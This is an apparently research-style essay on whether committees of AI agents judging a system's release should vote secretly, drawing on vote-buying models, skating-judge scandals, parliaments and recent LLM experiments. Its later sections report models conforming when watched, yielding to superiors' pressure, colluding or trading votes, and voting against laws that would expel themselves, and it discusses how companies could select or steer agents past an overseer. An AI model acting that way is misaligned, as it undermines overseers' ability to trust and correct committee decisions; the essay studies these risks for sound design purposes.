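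A payer who can see votes but can offer each member only a fixed sum for voting yes can still exploit members' uncertainty about whether their votes will decide the outcome. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, give an example with three members, each of whom would suffer a private loss between 0 and 1 if a proposal passed. The payer wants to be certain of two yes votes. If it bribes only two members, it must offer each of them 1, in case their losses are the largest possible, for a total of 2. If it makes the same offer to all three, slightly more than 8/27 each is enough, for a total of about 0.89.

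The third bribe lowers the price of the other two because it makes each member's vote less likely to decide the outcome. Suppose every member whose loss is below v accepts. The chance that exactly one of the other two votes yes is 2v(1 − v), so a member with a loss of exactly v expects to lose 2v²(1 − v) by accepting. This expected loss is largest at v = 2/3, where it is 8/27. If the bribe is higher than that, members with larger and larger losses accept, until all three do. In general, the cheapest plan bribes at least about one and a half times as many members as the payer needs votes, or every member if the committee is too small for that. In a committee of five, this means bribing at least four. The number rises as the members' possible losses become more spread out, and with enough spread, bribing everyone is cheapest, however large the committee.

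*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, an earlier version of this study, applies the idea to the union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who, according to testimony, tried to persuade jurors that he had already bought the jury. Such a rumor makes visible votes cheaper to buy, because each juror feels less responsible for the verdict. When votes are secret, the rumor hurts the payer, because a member who thinks the decision is settled has no reason to vote against its own assessment for a reward it expects to get anyway.

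A payer who can tie payment only to the outcome can also try to raise p. If two of the five members are certain to vote no, the payer can make offers to exactly the other three. Each of them is then pivotal as long as the other two comply, so the price falls back to c. This plan is fragile, because a member who suspects that either of the others will vote no has no reason to vote yes.

Secrecy also works less well against a single payer. Vardy and Morgan (2007), in *On the Buyability of Voting Bodies*, treat a secret ballot as a rule that forces interest groups to pay for outcomes instead of votes. They find that it is an effective defense when opposing groups compete to buy the committee, but much less effective when only one side is buying. Enlarging the committee makes it harder to buy when there is one payer, but can make it easier to buy when payers compete. In the release example, all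 the pressure is for a yes, so secrecy offers less protection, and a company that expects to earn enough from the release may still pay the higher price.

### Paying members to stay away

Once New York's party workers could no longer see how people voted, they paid opponents to stay home. In *Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot*, Morgan and Vardy (2012) explain why this method suits a secret ballot. In their model, paying for abstention is never the best plan when voting is open, but when voting is secret, the best plan is to pay lukewarm supporters to turn up and lukewarm opponents to stay home. The model also implies that the secret ballot leads more voters to act against their own preferences and may even make an election cheaper to buy.

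On the release committee, a missing ballot has the same effect as a no. Suppose a rival company wants to delay the release and approaches a member that leans toward yes. Buying a secret no would cost the company about 2.7c. Paying the member not to vote would avoid the extra cost that secrecy adds, because the company can check whether the member voted.

A deploying organization can keep its own agent from voting without paying anyone, by switching it off on the day and blaming a server fault. The committee can make abstention a choice on the secret ballot, so that members can abstain without being absent, but it also needs a rule for ballots that never arrive. For example, a substitute member run by another organization could vote instead.

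Vote buyers can also tie rewards to the exact vote count. *Buying votes with imperfect local knowledge and a secret ballot* shows that this can get bribed voters to vote as agreed when small groups report their results separately.

### Vote trading between companies

Two companies can trade votes without using money. Company A wants its system released this month and company B wants its own released next month, so each promises that its member will vote for the other's release.

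Suppose A's member votes yes on A's release, and the three members other than A's and B's each vote yes with probability 0.5. The release passes seven times out of eight if B's member keeps the promise and votes yes, and half the time if B's member votes no. A would know whether B cheated if the votes were visible. When they are secret, A sees only the result, and the release fails one time in eight even when B keeps the promise.

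Suppose B loses c by keeping the promise, perhaps because the release helps a competitor, and its future trades with A are worth V. If A can see the vote and ends the arrangement when B cheats, B keeps its promise when V > c. If A can only end the arrangement after a failed release, cheating raises the chance of a break by 3/8, so B keeps its promise only when (3/8)V > c. V is smaller in this case too, because even an honest partnership will eventually end over a failed release that neither side caused. B also cannot confirm that its own agent voted as promised.

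Secrecy weakens useful agreements in the same way. Dal Bó points out that members could defeat a briber by contracting among themselves, with those who vote yes paying those who vote no. Such a pact needs money and enforcement, which is one reason legislators might want disciplined parties. Under a secret ballot, nobody can enforce the pact because nobody knows who broke it.

A secret ballot also makes vote trading harder for outsiders to notice. With a public record, a journalist or regulator could see that A's and B's members always supported each other's products and opposed everyone else's. Figure skating had this problem when it stopped showing which judge gave which score. A committee can let its overseer look for such patterns, or publish only the mix of conflicts among its members, but the other companies can no longer look for them themselves.

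Secret ballots do not deter members from voting alike without a deal. If all five companies build their agents on the same underlying model, and agents built on that model tend to read doubtful test results as reassuring, they may all vote yes on the same weak evidence. Secrecy weakens collusion by letting members break a deal without being caught, but these agents have no deal to break. Secrecy also hides the matching votes that would have revealed their shared tendency.

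Shared origins also make the price calculation less reliable, because the formula for p assumes that members vote independently. Five copies of one agent that receive the same offer will probably all accept or all refuse. An agent that expects this might treat its choice as deciding the whole vote. Its p would then be close to 1, and secrecy would add almost nothing to the price.

### Selecting agents instead of rewarding them

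Selection works even on an agent that does not care about rewards, because the company keeps the versions that vote yes and replaces the rest.

Dal Bó describes the same kind of filter in legislatures, where it does some good. Suppose a bad bill passes because some legislators took bribes. If votes are secret, constituents know that a majority was corrupt but not which members. They replace everybody, and the newcomers are as likely to be corrupt as any other citizen. If votes are public, constituents remove only the legislators who voted for the bill, and over time the legislature fills with honest members. A company that removes agents for honest no votes uses the same filter to get rid of honest members.

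Secrecy interferes with selection by withholding data on how each agent votes. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new agent votes yes or no on borderline cases, and the other four members each vote yes with probability 0.5. If the company sees the agent's vote, it needs only one case to find out. If it sees only the committee's decisions, it has to infer the vote from how often the committee approves borderline cases, which is 69% of the time with a yes voter in the seat and 31% with a no voter. The difference is p again, 0.375.

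Each approval multiplies the odds that the agent is a yes voter by 2.2, and each rejection divides them by 2.2. If the company starts at even odds and the agent is a yes voter, the company needs about eleven decisions, on average, to become 95% sure. If the other members vote yes 80% of the time, it needs more than twice as many.

The protection is therefore weaker when the committee votes more often. If a committee decides two releases a year, the company would need years to work out how its agent votes, and by then it would probably have replaced the agent for other reasons. A company with an agent on a panel that screens thousands of messages a day could work this out within minutes, even if no ballot leaked. Drawing members at random for each case, as GenLayer does with its validators, would help only if the companies could not find out whose agents had served.

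This assumes that the deploying organization cannot learn the agent's vote in another way, such as by reading its memory or by replay. Dal Bó notes that if the payer can see secret votes through a spy, making the votes public is strictly better, because the constituents then know as much as the payer. An organization with full access to its agent's computer can see the vote just as the spy can, so a ballot that is secret from everyone except that organization would be worse than an open vote.

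### When committees decide better in public

Publishing votes can also change decisions when nobody is bribing or threatening the members. Most economic models of this effect assume that members have career concerns, meaning they want to look competent to whoever decides their future. These models can apply even to AI agents without ambitions, because selection will favor the same behavior if users keep the agents that look competent.

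*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) studies a single expert instead of a committee, and distinguishes between seeing what the expert did and seeing how it turned out. In its example, two situations are equally likely, and half of all experts are good. A good expert always recognizes the first situation but can only guess in the second, and a bad expert guesses in both. If the first situation is that a system has a hidden flaw, reporting a flaw is a sign of ability. An expert whose report is visible therefore does best to report a flaw whatever the evidence suggests, and is right half the time. If observers learn only whether the expert was right, the expert follows the evidence and is right five times out of eight.

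The expert in this model cares only about reputation and does not know whether it is a good or bad expert. Hiding the report helps only when one answer is a much stronger sign of ability than the other. If both answers are about equally strong signs, the expert follows the evidence even if the report is published, and publishing it helps observers judge the expert.

When a committee votes in secret, observers judge every member by the joint decision. *Decision making in committees* (Levy, 2007) finds that members who care about their reputations then tend to vote for the outcome the voting rule favors. If a reform needs a supermajority, for example, they vote against it more often than they would in public. If its members behaved the same way, a release committee that voted in secret and required four yes votes out of five might approve releases less often than its designers intended. With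 the right voting rule, though, a secret committee may decide better than a public one.

Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, tested a related model on 132 students in Zurich. Each committee had two members, who tried to work out the color of a jar, and it chose red only if both voted for it. On average, a quarter of the members knew the color for certain, and the rest had a hint that was right 55% of the time. Members earned money only by convincing an observer that they had known the color for certain.

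Committees chose the wrong color 27.0% of the time when the observer saw only the decision, 30.8% when the observer also saw the votes, and 33.3% when the observer could also read the discussion. Publishing the votes alone produced more than half of this increase, although in theory it should have made no difference because members could still pool what they knew in private. Members with weak hints had a reason to stick to them, because changing their minds would have shown that they were unsure.

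Publicity reduced one kind of mistake and increased the other, which the totals do not show. When blue, the default, was correct, fully public committees were wrong 15.8% of the time and secret committees 28.3%. When red was correct, fully public committees were wrong 50.7% of the time and secret committees 25.8%. Publicity made members slower to agree, so committees rarely left the default. If "do not release" is the default and the two situations are equally likely, these figures favor the public committee once a wrong release is about twice as harmful as a wrong delay. Many people would say it is far more harmful than that. However, the result depends on the unanimity rule, and a majority of five is easier to reach.

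None of the members in that experiment preferred one color for its own sake. *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees* (Mattozzi and Nakaguma, 2022) adds such a bias and lets members abstain. Competent members know the right answer, and incompetent members know nothing. All of them benefit from a correct decision, from getting their preferred option, and from looking competent. Public voting encourages biased but competent members to vote correctly, because observers will give them credit. It also encourages incompetent members to vote when they would do better to abstain and leave the decision to others. Public voting therefore works better when biases are large, and secret voting works better when they are small.

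Their experiment put 216 students in Bologna into committees of three. Each member received 10 points for a correct group decision, and a bonus of either 1 or 14 points if the group chose the member's assigned color. Instead of real observers, the experiment paid for each correct vote, 9 points to represent public voting and 1 to represent secret voting. With these payments, a committee in which everyone follows their bias is stable when

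bias ≥ 10 + 2 × (payment for a correct vote).

A bias must exceed 12 points in secret voting, or 28 in public voting, to override a member's information, so a bias of 14 should do so only in secret. Committees with this bias were right 77.8% of the time in public and 66.5% in secret. Among informed members whose bias pointed the wrong way, 79% voted correctly in public and 41% in secret. With the small bias, secret committees were right slightly more often, 85.4% against 84.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant over the whole experiment. It was significant in the last five rounds, when secret committees were right 88.9% of the time and public ones 76.9%.

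This argument for publishing votes does not carry over to the release example, even though two of the companies there have a great deal to gain. Mattozzi and Nakaguma assume that everyone eventually learns the right answer and that observers reward members who voted for it. An impatient company rewards a yes whether or not the system is safe, and it may be years before anyone learns whether it was. Dal Bó's model covers observers of this kind, and in it public voting is a safe choice only if the people who hold members to account are well informed and exert strong pressure for the right vote. Secrecy is better when they reward the wrong one.

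The large-bias result is more useful for an agent whose company has trained it to favor a yes, a bias that secrecy does not remove. An overseer that saw the agent's votes and rewarded accuracy might correct the bias, as long as the company could not see the votes too. Mattozzi and Nakaguma also have to assume that members cannot credibly reveal their secret votes afterward. Otherwise everyone who had voted correctly would reveal their vote, and the ballot would effectively be public.

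## What happened when expert committees hid or published their votes

In economic models, secrecy can make a committee's decisions better or worse, depending on who is watching and what they reward. Some real committees have tried both secret and public votes. Figure skating is the most useful case for AI committees, because it stopped publishing which judge gave which mark after a national federation allegedly told its judge how to vote. The sport hid the names for fourteen seasons and then resumed publishing them.

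### The French judge

At the 2002 Winter Olympics, five judges ranked a Russian pair above a Canadian pair that most observers thought had skated better. One of the five, Marie-Reine Le Gougne of France, said that Didier Gailhaguet, the head of the French skating federation, had pressured her to vote for the Russians, allegedly in exchange for Russia's support for a French couple in ice dancing. She later withdrew the accusation and said that officials of the International Skating Union (ISU), the sport's governing body, had harassed her into making it.

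The ISU heard 13 witnesses and concluded that Gailhaguet had given the order and Le Gougne had followed it. It banned both for three years, according to CBS News' *French Skategate Pair Frozen Out* (2002). Both denied wrongdoing. The Canadians received gold medals too.

Under the rules of the time, a pair won if five of the nine judges ranked it first, even if the other four ranked it last, so a deal among five judges was enough to decide the result. Because the sport published each judge's marks by name, the parties to a deal could check afterward that everyone had kept it.

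From the 2002–03 season, the International Skating Union (ISU) published judges' marks without their names. It argued that a judge could now ignore a federation's orders or secretly break a deal. It also enlarged the panels and had a computer choose at random which judges' marks would count. In the version that Sportcal describes, the computer picked nine judges out of twelve, and the ISU then dropped the highest and lowest of the nine marks. The random choice made it harder to be sure of fixing a result, but it also added luck. At the 2006 world championships, the silver and bronze medalists in pairs would have swapped places without the random choice.

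The American federation opposed anonymous marks because they would stop outsiders from monitoring the judges, and it kept publishing judges' names at its own national competitions. The ISU responded to such concerns by promising to monitor the judges itself.

### Measuring favoritism without names

When marks are published with the judges' names, a researcher can compare a judge's mark for a skater from the same country with the other judges' marks for the same performance. Anonymity made this impossible. Even with names, the comparison can understate bias, because judges who have traded votes with the judge from the skater's country will inflate their marks too, making that judge's mark look less unusual.

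Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, used a method that avoids both problems. He compared each skater's scores at events where a compatriot was on the panel with the same skater's scores at events without one. In simplified form, his model is

s = b·j + a + n + e,

where s is the skater's score from the whole panel, and j is 1 if a compatriot is on the panel and 0 if not. The skater's usual level is a, the generosity of the marking in that round is n, and e covers everything else. The number of interest is b, the average advantage of having a compatriot on the panel. It combines the compatriot's own favoritism with any help from the other judges.

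| Seasons | Scoring system | Names published with marks | Events | Performances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–02 | old | yes | 16 | 2,976 |
| 2002–04 | old | no | 23 | 3,678 |
| 2003–09 | new | no | 107 | 15,159 |

The first two rows are the best test of anonymity because the scoring system was the same in both. The advantage of having a compatriot on the panel was about 20% larger after the ISU removed the judges' names, but the increase was not statistically significant. The average panel had also grown from 8.4 judges to 11.1, which should have reduced each judge's influence.

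Under the new scoring system, favoritism in total scores was again slightly higher than before the scandal, even though about half of the variation in those scores now came from parts that judges did not control, such as points for difficulty.

Zitzewitz found that when a compatriot was judging, skaters got higher marks only where the marks depended on judgment. Their difficulty points and deductions for falls did not change. If skaters performed better in front of a compatriot, perhaps because they chose those events or felt more at ease, they should also have attempted harder programs or fallen less often.

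These results give little sign that anonymity improved judging. They do not prove that it made judging worse, because every international event changed its rules at once and left no comparison group. The lack of improvement is more surprising because the scandal alone might have made judges more careful for a while.

Anonymity may have reduced vote trading, because judges could no longer verify that their partners had kept a deal, but it may also have encouraged judges to favor skaters from their own countries, because the public could no longer see who gave which mark. These two effects may have canceled out. In the 2000–02 data, a judge from the skater's own country raised the skater's mark about three times as much as each of the other judges did. The other judges together still supplied 70–75% of the total advantage, because there were several of them. Zitzewitz could not repeat this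 calculation for the later years without the judges' names.

He did find indirect signs that vote trading continued. Under the new system, a compatriot on a skater's own panel raised the judges' marks by 0.390 points, and one on another discipline's panel at the same event raised them by 0.094. National taste does not easily explain the second effect, because a judge in ice dancing, for example, has no direct say over the pairs result. A trade of votes between the two panels would explain it, and a deal of that kind was alleged in 2002.

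The ISU still published the individual marks, but without the judges' names. A federation could therefore count the high marks its skater had received, which may have been enough to keep some deals going.

Zitzewitz blames the ISU's weak internal monitoring. Anyone can look for bias in public votes, and rival analysts can correct one another, but a body with sole access to the votes may have reasons not to look very hard. BuzzFeed News' *Top-Level Figure Skating Judges Consistently Favor Skaters From Their Home Countries* later rebuilt the ISU's test, which looked for marks too far from the panel's average. The test flagged barely 1% of the marks for technical elements and even fewer of the artistic ones. Because it checked each performance separately, a judge could give compatriots a small boost for years without setting it off. An overseer with sole access to an AI committee's votes could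 make the same mistake.

### Why the names came back

At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, the Russian skater Adelina Sotnikova beat Yuna Kim of South Korea to the gold medal. One of the judges, Alla Shekhovtseva, was married to a senior official of the Russian federation, and people saw her hugging Sotnikova backstage. The International Skating Union (ISU) rejected South Korea's complaint. Its reviewers said that Shekhovtseva's marks were within the acceptable range, but nobody outside the ISU could check this because the marks were anonymous.

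A few months later, the ISU's members voted on whether to end anonymity. Smith (2014), in *South Korea embraces anonymous judging at ISU Congress*, cites unnamed sources who said 30 members voted in favor and 24 against, short of the required two-thirds majority. South Korea voted to keep the marks anonymous.

The ISU's members voted almost unanimously in 2016 to end anonymity, and judges' names returned in the 2016–17 season. The ISU said this would make it possible to trace bias. Its outgoing president, Ottavio Cinquanta, opposed the change because he feared collusion would return (AP, *Jan Dijkema elected president of International Skating Union*, 2016).

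Publishing the names made favoritism easy to see but did not end it. BuzzFeed News compared judges' marks with their colleagues' across more than 1,600 performances and found that judges gave skaters from their own country 3.4 points more on average. For 27 of the more than 200 judges, the odds of such a consistent pattern arising by chance were below 1 in 100,000. The ISU had not publicly punished any of the 27 for bias, and 16 of them went on to judge at the 2018 Olympics. The average advantage at those Games was 3.9 points, according to BuzzFeed News. These figures cover only a judge's own marks, while Zitzewitz measured the effect on the whole panel's score, so we cannot tell from them whether favoritism rose or fell when the names came back.

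At the 2026 Winter Olympics, a French ice dance judge put the French couple nearly eight points ahead of the Americans in the free dance. Fans could identify the judge this time, and AP reported that the Americans would have won gold without that judge's scores. The ISU said it had full confidence in the scoring, and the result did not change.

### Who chooses the judges

Judges in ski jumping, where style marks make up part of the score, favor athletes from their own countries, as skating judges do. Zitzewitz (2014), in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, explains that the international ski federation chooses the judges for events such as the Olympics and tends to pick the least biased. In skating, the national federations choose the judges and tend to pick the most biased.

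A ski jumping judge who hopes to go to the Olympics therefore has a reason to be fair at minor events. Zitzewitz found that these judges showed less favoritism at minor events, while skating judges showed more. In his later skating data, however, the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel was smaller at junior events than at major ones, which complicates this contrast.

When an athlete had a compatriot on the panel, the other judges in ski jumping lowered their marks slightly, which canceled the advantage, while those in skating raised theirs. *Nationalistic bias among international experts* (2022), which covers ski jumping from 2010 to 2017, confirmed that judges favored compatriots but found no significant adjustment by the others. Ski jumping judges may therefore not correct for one another's bias, but there was no sign that they traded votes either.

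Comparing two sports cannot isolate the effect of appointment, because the sports also differ in how much of the score depends on taste. But appointment would plausibly matter more than secrecy. Even if a federation cannot see how a judge marks at the world championships, it can send a judge whose marks it liked at national competitions. Similarly, a company can test several agents in private and send the one that favors it most to a committee.

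In the release example, each of the five companies chooses its own agent, as skating federations choose their own judges. The committee could work more like ski jumping if each company submitted several agents and the overseer tested them on cases with known answers, then seated the most accurate. The votes would still need to be secret because the companies would still run the agents.

Organizations that benefit from appointing committee members may be slow to give up that power. After 2002, people in skating discussed having the ISU choose the judges, but the ISU apparently never did. Hersh reports in *Feckless ISU members vote to keep allowing indefensible judging conflict of interest* that in 2018 the ISU's members refused even to debate a proposal to stop presidents of national federations from judging major events. In July 2026 the ISU appointed its first head of officials for figure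 skating, as part of an effort to better train and evaluate officials.

### Swiss legislators and their parties

Until 2014, members of the upper house of the Swiss parliament voted by raising their hands. After several counting errors, the house introduced electronic voting mid-term and began publishing how each member voted on certain questions, including the final vote on each bill. The lower house had published its members' votes online since 2007, and both houses held their final votes on identical bills on the same day. Benesch, Bütler and Hofer (2018) could therefore use the lower house as a comparison group in *Transparency in parliamentary voting*.

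*Who Benefits from More Transparency in Parliamentary Voting?*, a summary by Benesch, Bütler and Hofer (2019) of their own study, covers 298 final votes and about 68,000 individual decisions. Before the reform that made their votes public, members of the upper house voted against their party's majority about 10% of the time. Publication reduced this by 1.9 percentage points, or about a fifth. The estimate for the whole house is only weakly significant, but differences among members help explain it. Those who planned to run again reduced their deviations by 2.7 points, while those who were retiring did not change significantly.

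Parties seem to have gained more from this than voters did. Members with safe seats reduced their deviations from the party line by 2.5 points more than members in close races, who should have changed the most if voters had wanted more party discipline. Two members from the same canton but different parties also became less likely to vote together, although such agreement usually reflected what the canton's typical voter wanted.

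The votes had never been fully secret. Parliament had put videos of its sessions online since 2006, and the researchers could read 86% of the upper house's earlier votes directly from them. Checking the videos was inconvenient and few people did it, which seems to have given members some freedom from their parties. An AI agent has similar protection if its company keeps logs but rarely reads them, but it would lose that protection once somebody wrote a program to search the logs.

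### Central bankers and their transcripts

In 1993, the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings after a five-year delay. It already published its members' votes by name. Staff had kept transcripts of earlier meetings without most members knowing, so those transcripts show how members talked when they thought nobody outside would read their words.

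Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared the meetings before and after the change. Members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's interest rate proposals. This suggests that publishing a debate can suppress objections even when the votes are public.

Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) also found a benefit in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*. They used software to sort the topics in transcripts from 1987 to 2006 and compared newer members with experienced ones, on the theory that the newer ones have more reputation to gain or lose. After 1993, newer members prepared more thoroughly and cited more data, but took less part in back-and-forth discussion. A measure of members' influence on later discussion suggested that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the loss of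 back-and-forth.

A committee of AI agents could try to get both by publishing the reasons for its decision and keeping the discussion private. The published reasons would need to omit anything that revealed who had supported them.

### Judges whose governments can replace them

Governments nominate the judges of many international courts, and some can later refuse to renew a judge's term. In *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017), Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argue that such a court can fully achieve at most two of three things: independent judges, judges who answer to governments through reappointment, and published individual votes. If governments can see a judge's votes and decide whether the judge stays, the judge is less independent.

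Judges on the European Union's Court of Justice serve renewable six-year terms, but the court publishes only a joint judgment, with no dissents or vote counts. Judges on the European Court of Human Rights can publish dissents under their own names, but they serve a single nine-year term, so no government can reward or punish them through reappointment. Dunoff and Pollack rely on the courts' rules and interviews with judges, so their argument about incentives is well informed, but they don't measure how much secrecy changes votes.

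Joint judgments protect judges less when few of them hear a case. At the World Trade Organization, three members of the Appellate Body decided each appeal. In 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of one member, Seung Wha Chang, because it objected to rulings in cases he had helped decide.

A single-term limit would protect an AI agent from pressure less well than it protects a human judge. A company that saw its agent's votes could not punish the agent by denying it a second term, but it could use the votes to train the next agent it sent.

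### Dropping the highest and lowest scores

A committee that gives scores can limit favoritism without hiding any of them by trimming, which means dropping the highest and lowest scores before taking the average. Suppose five of six judges give a performance 84, 85, 86, 87 and 88. The sixth thinks it deserves 86 but gives it 95 to help a compatriot. Without trimming, the inflated score raises the average from 86 to 87.5. With trimming, it raises the average only to 86.5, and a score of 99 would have the same effect.

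Trimming does not completely remove a biased judge's influence. The panel drops the 95 but keeps the 88, which it would otherwise have dropped as the highest score. A biased judge therefore still has some reason to exaggerate, unless being seen to give a dropped score is embarrassing.

Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026, *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*) tested how judges respond when the highest and lowest scores are dropped. They studied freeski halfpipe, an Olympic event in which skiers perform tricks in a large channel of snow. Through 2018, five judges scored each run and all their scores counted. From the 2018–19 season, panels usually had six judges and dropped the highest and lowest scores. The sport published every judge's scores by name throughout.

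The study covers 29,383 scores. Before the change, judges scored compatriots 0.365 points higher than the other judges did for the same run. Afterward the difference was 0.125 points, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The 66% fall was not itself statistically significant across the whole sample. Adding a sixth judge could explain a fall of at most 20%.

After the sport introduced trimming, favoritism fell significantly in men's finals, from 0.635 points to 0.105, but barely changed in women's finals, from 0.477 to 0.468. At about the same time, the sport also introduced an automatic alert for large gaps between judges' scores. The alert may explain some of the improvement, although the spread of scores for each run did not shrink.

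Skating also drops the highest and lowest marks for each part of a performance, but favoritism persists. A judge who raises many marks slightly can keep most of them from being dropped.

Trimming is also weak against two members who push in the same direction. Suppose the five members of the release committee score the system's safety from 0 to 100. Three give it 40, 45 and 50, and the agents of the two impatient companies both give it 100. The plain average is 67. Dropping the highest and lowest scores only reduces it to 65, because one of the two inflated scores still counts. The median, or middle score, is 50, and the two companies cannot raise it further.

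A majority vote works like a median, because an extreme opinion counts no more than a mild one. This protects the committee from a biased minority, but Zitzewitz notes that it may encourage members to build a biased majority. Figure skating used a majority rule in 2002, and the alleged deal involved exactly the five judges needed for a majority.

### When secrecy helped and when it hid bias

Hiding votes helps most when members would judge independently if left alone but someone with power over their future wants a particular answer. The Swiss upper house fits this description best. Its members were willing to vote against their parties, but those who still had careers to protect did so less often once the parties could easily look up their votes.

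Anonymity could not make skating judges independent, because their federations had often chosen them for their bias. The federations still chose the judges after the names were hidden, and outsiders could no longer criticize the judging as effectively. The International Skating Union's own checks were too weak to replace that criticism.

The release committee could fail in the same way if each company picks an agent that favors it and nobody examines the votes properly. The committee should settle who chooses the agents before it decides who may see their votes. If the companies insist on choosing their own, hiding the votes from them will achieve less, and the committee will depend more on an overseer that can see the votes and remove a biased member.

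## How AI agents vote when watched, pressed or tempted to collude

Studies of skating judges and legislators have to compare different events or different years. With AI agents, a researcher can ask the same model the same question twice and change only the sentence about who will see the vote, which makes the effect of secrecy easier to isolate. But the results go out of date quickly, and two models from the same company can behave quite differently.

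### Named and anonymous ballots

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) had six models vote on whether a meeting of 20 should display a banana or an apple. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and reported that several colleagues preferred the other. One version said the ballot was named and the whole group would see the vote, and another said the ballot was secret. Neither fruit is the right answer, so a model that switches only when the ballot is named is probably not switching to be correct.

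When four colleagues took the other side, four of the six models followed them more often on the named ballot: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 and the larger of two Llama 3.1 models. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot, but it switched much more often when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Mentioning the review made every model conform more except the smaller Llama, which did not conform in any version.

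The prompt did not specify what the reviewer would reward, and the models seem to have treated agreement as the safe choice. In the release example, the two impatient companies would make their wishes much clearer.

This experiment is weak evidence about serious decisions. A model has little reason to defend a preference for apples that the prompt just assigned to it. Bito and colleagues repeated each version 120 times, but they ran five of the models at settings that produce nearly the same answer every time, so the repeats add little. The newest model tested, GPT-5.1, is about a year old, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024.

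*Beyond the Strongest LLM* had four models from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4) answer graduate-level science questions and vote on which of their answers was best. When each answer was labeled with the model that wrote it, ties rose from 14.1% of questions to 23.2%, mostly because models voted for their own answers more often. GPT-5 voted for its own answer 88.4% of the time, up from 81.0%, and its answers won 40.9% of the questions, up from 29.8%.

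In another version, the answers stayed anonymous, but each model could see the votes already cast and the reasons for them. The answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time, up from 54.1%. Some models wrote that they were choosing an answer because it already had a majority.

Hiding who wrote an answer therefore discourages members from voting for themselves or for a famous name, while hiding the votes discourages them from following whoever votes first. The release committee votes "yes" or "no", and neither option has an author, so hiding authorship would matter only for the arguments members exchange beforehand. In both experiments, the observers were other members of the group. Only the performance review resembled pressure from an employer.

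### Pressure from clients and superiors

*Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) tested how nine models current in November 2026 responded to pressure from superiors. Each model estimated account balances for a fictional manufacturer on behalf of a human auditor. In one case, the manufacturer had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected $1.95 million. Management gave two reasons, each explaining $550,000 of the gap, but had documents for only one, so the evidence supported $1.4 million.

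After the model gave its estimate, it received a message that called the figure too high or too low but offered no new evidence. The sender was the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of the auditor or the client's chief financial officer. The experiment produced 6,480 replies, some of them to a neutral request to confirm the estimate. Wang analyzed the 5,565 replies that followed a correct first estimate. The table gives the share of replies in which the model moved its estimate noticeably in the direction the sender wanted.

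| Sender | Wanted | Six GPT-6 and Claude models | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | lower | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Client | higher | 4% | 92% | 4% |
| Colleague | lower | 1% | 11% | 35% |
| Colleague | higher | 19% | 100% | 50% |
| Partner | lower | 2% | 100% | 90% |
| Partner | higher | 25% | 100% | 92% |

The ninth model, Granite 4.2 30B, started from the correct figure too rarely for a useful test.

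A client would normally want the lower figure, because setting aside less money makes profits look higher. No model gave in to that request to a statistically significant degree, and the nine models together lowered the estimate in only 2 of 371 replies. The GPT-6 and Claude models also resisted when the partner wanted less caution, but they often agreed to be more cautious. The rate varied widely, with Claude Opus 5.5 raising its estimate for the partner 2% of the time and Claude Haiku 5.5 doing so 50% of the time.

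Some messages also contained a career incentive. The partner mentioned the next round of promotions, or the client's financial officer mentioned a job opening, and each hinted that the human auditor would have a good chance if the audit went well. Wang compared these messages with messages containing an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. The models gave way in 52 of 1,484 replies to messages with the incentive and in 194 of 1,484 replies to messages without it.

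Most models responded to the client's job hint by escalating the matter to someone more senior. They did this in 611 of 742 replies, compared with 40 of 742 when the client's message contained the irrelevant sentence. In response to the partner's hint, the three GPT-6 models escalated 72% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did.

Human auditors in earlier studies yielded to pressure from both superiors and clients, and career incentives usually moved them toward the client's position. The comparison is indirect because some of those studies used blunter instructions than Wang's polite objections. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that AI agents yield to pressure as people do.

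The results are less reassuring about pressure from a deploying organization, which resembles the partner more than the client. Gemma and Qwen did almost anything the partner asked. The career incentives applied to the human auditor, not the agent, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would respond to a threat to retrain or replace it. Wang warns that an agent's resistance to incentives is worth little if a user can remove it with a simple prompt. A deploying organization could do this because it writes its agent's instructions.

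Wang suggests that the models behaved alike where professional rules were explicit and differently where the rules left room for judgment. Auditing standards explicitly rule out a client's opinion as evidence but treat a partner's comments as a legitimate part of the work. A release committee could write a similar rule that a company's wishes are not evidence of safety. It would still need to test each model, since an agent might respond differently to pressure after its company switches it to a cheaper model.

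### When the outcome affects the voter

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave agents a stake of their own, though only within a game. Five agents share a fishery, propose laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law can limit catches, move money between agents or expel a member. In the harshest version, the lake cannot feed all five, so the group must expel a member or let one starve unless the agents have savings. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3.

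The agents often proposed expulsions but rarely passed them when the ballot named the victim. Some of the proposed laws expelled whoever met a general condition, and the agent that proposed such a law learned whom it would expel only from a preview of its effects. Agents running seven of the eight models were less willing to vote for their own law if it turned out to expel them. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own law 85% of the time when it expelled another agent and 3% of the time when it expelled Qwen itself.

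This suggests that models can consider consequences for themselves when they vote. But expulsion depended on whether the law passed, not on how the agent had voted, so it was not retaliation. A model may also behave differently when playing a fisher in a game than when judging a real safety report.

Wording had an even larger effect. Rehm kept an expulsion law the same and added a short note to the prompt, such as a reminder of the agent's duty to the community. Changing one sentence could raise agents' approval of their own expulsion from 2.5% to 91%. A company that writes its agent's instructions controls many such sentences.

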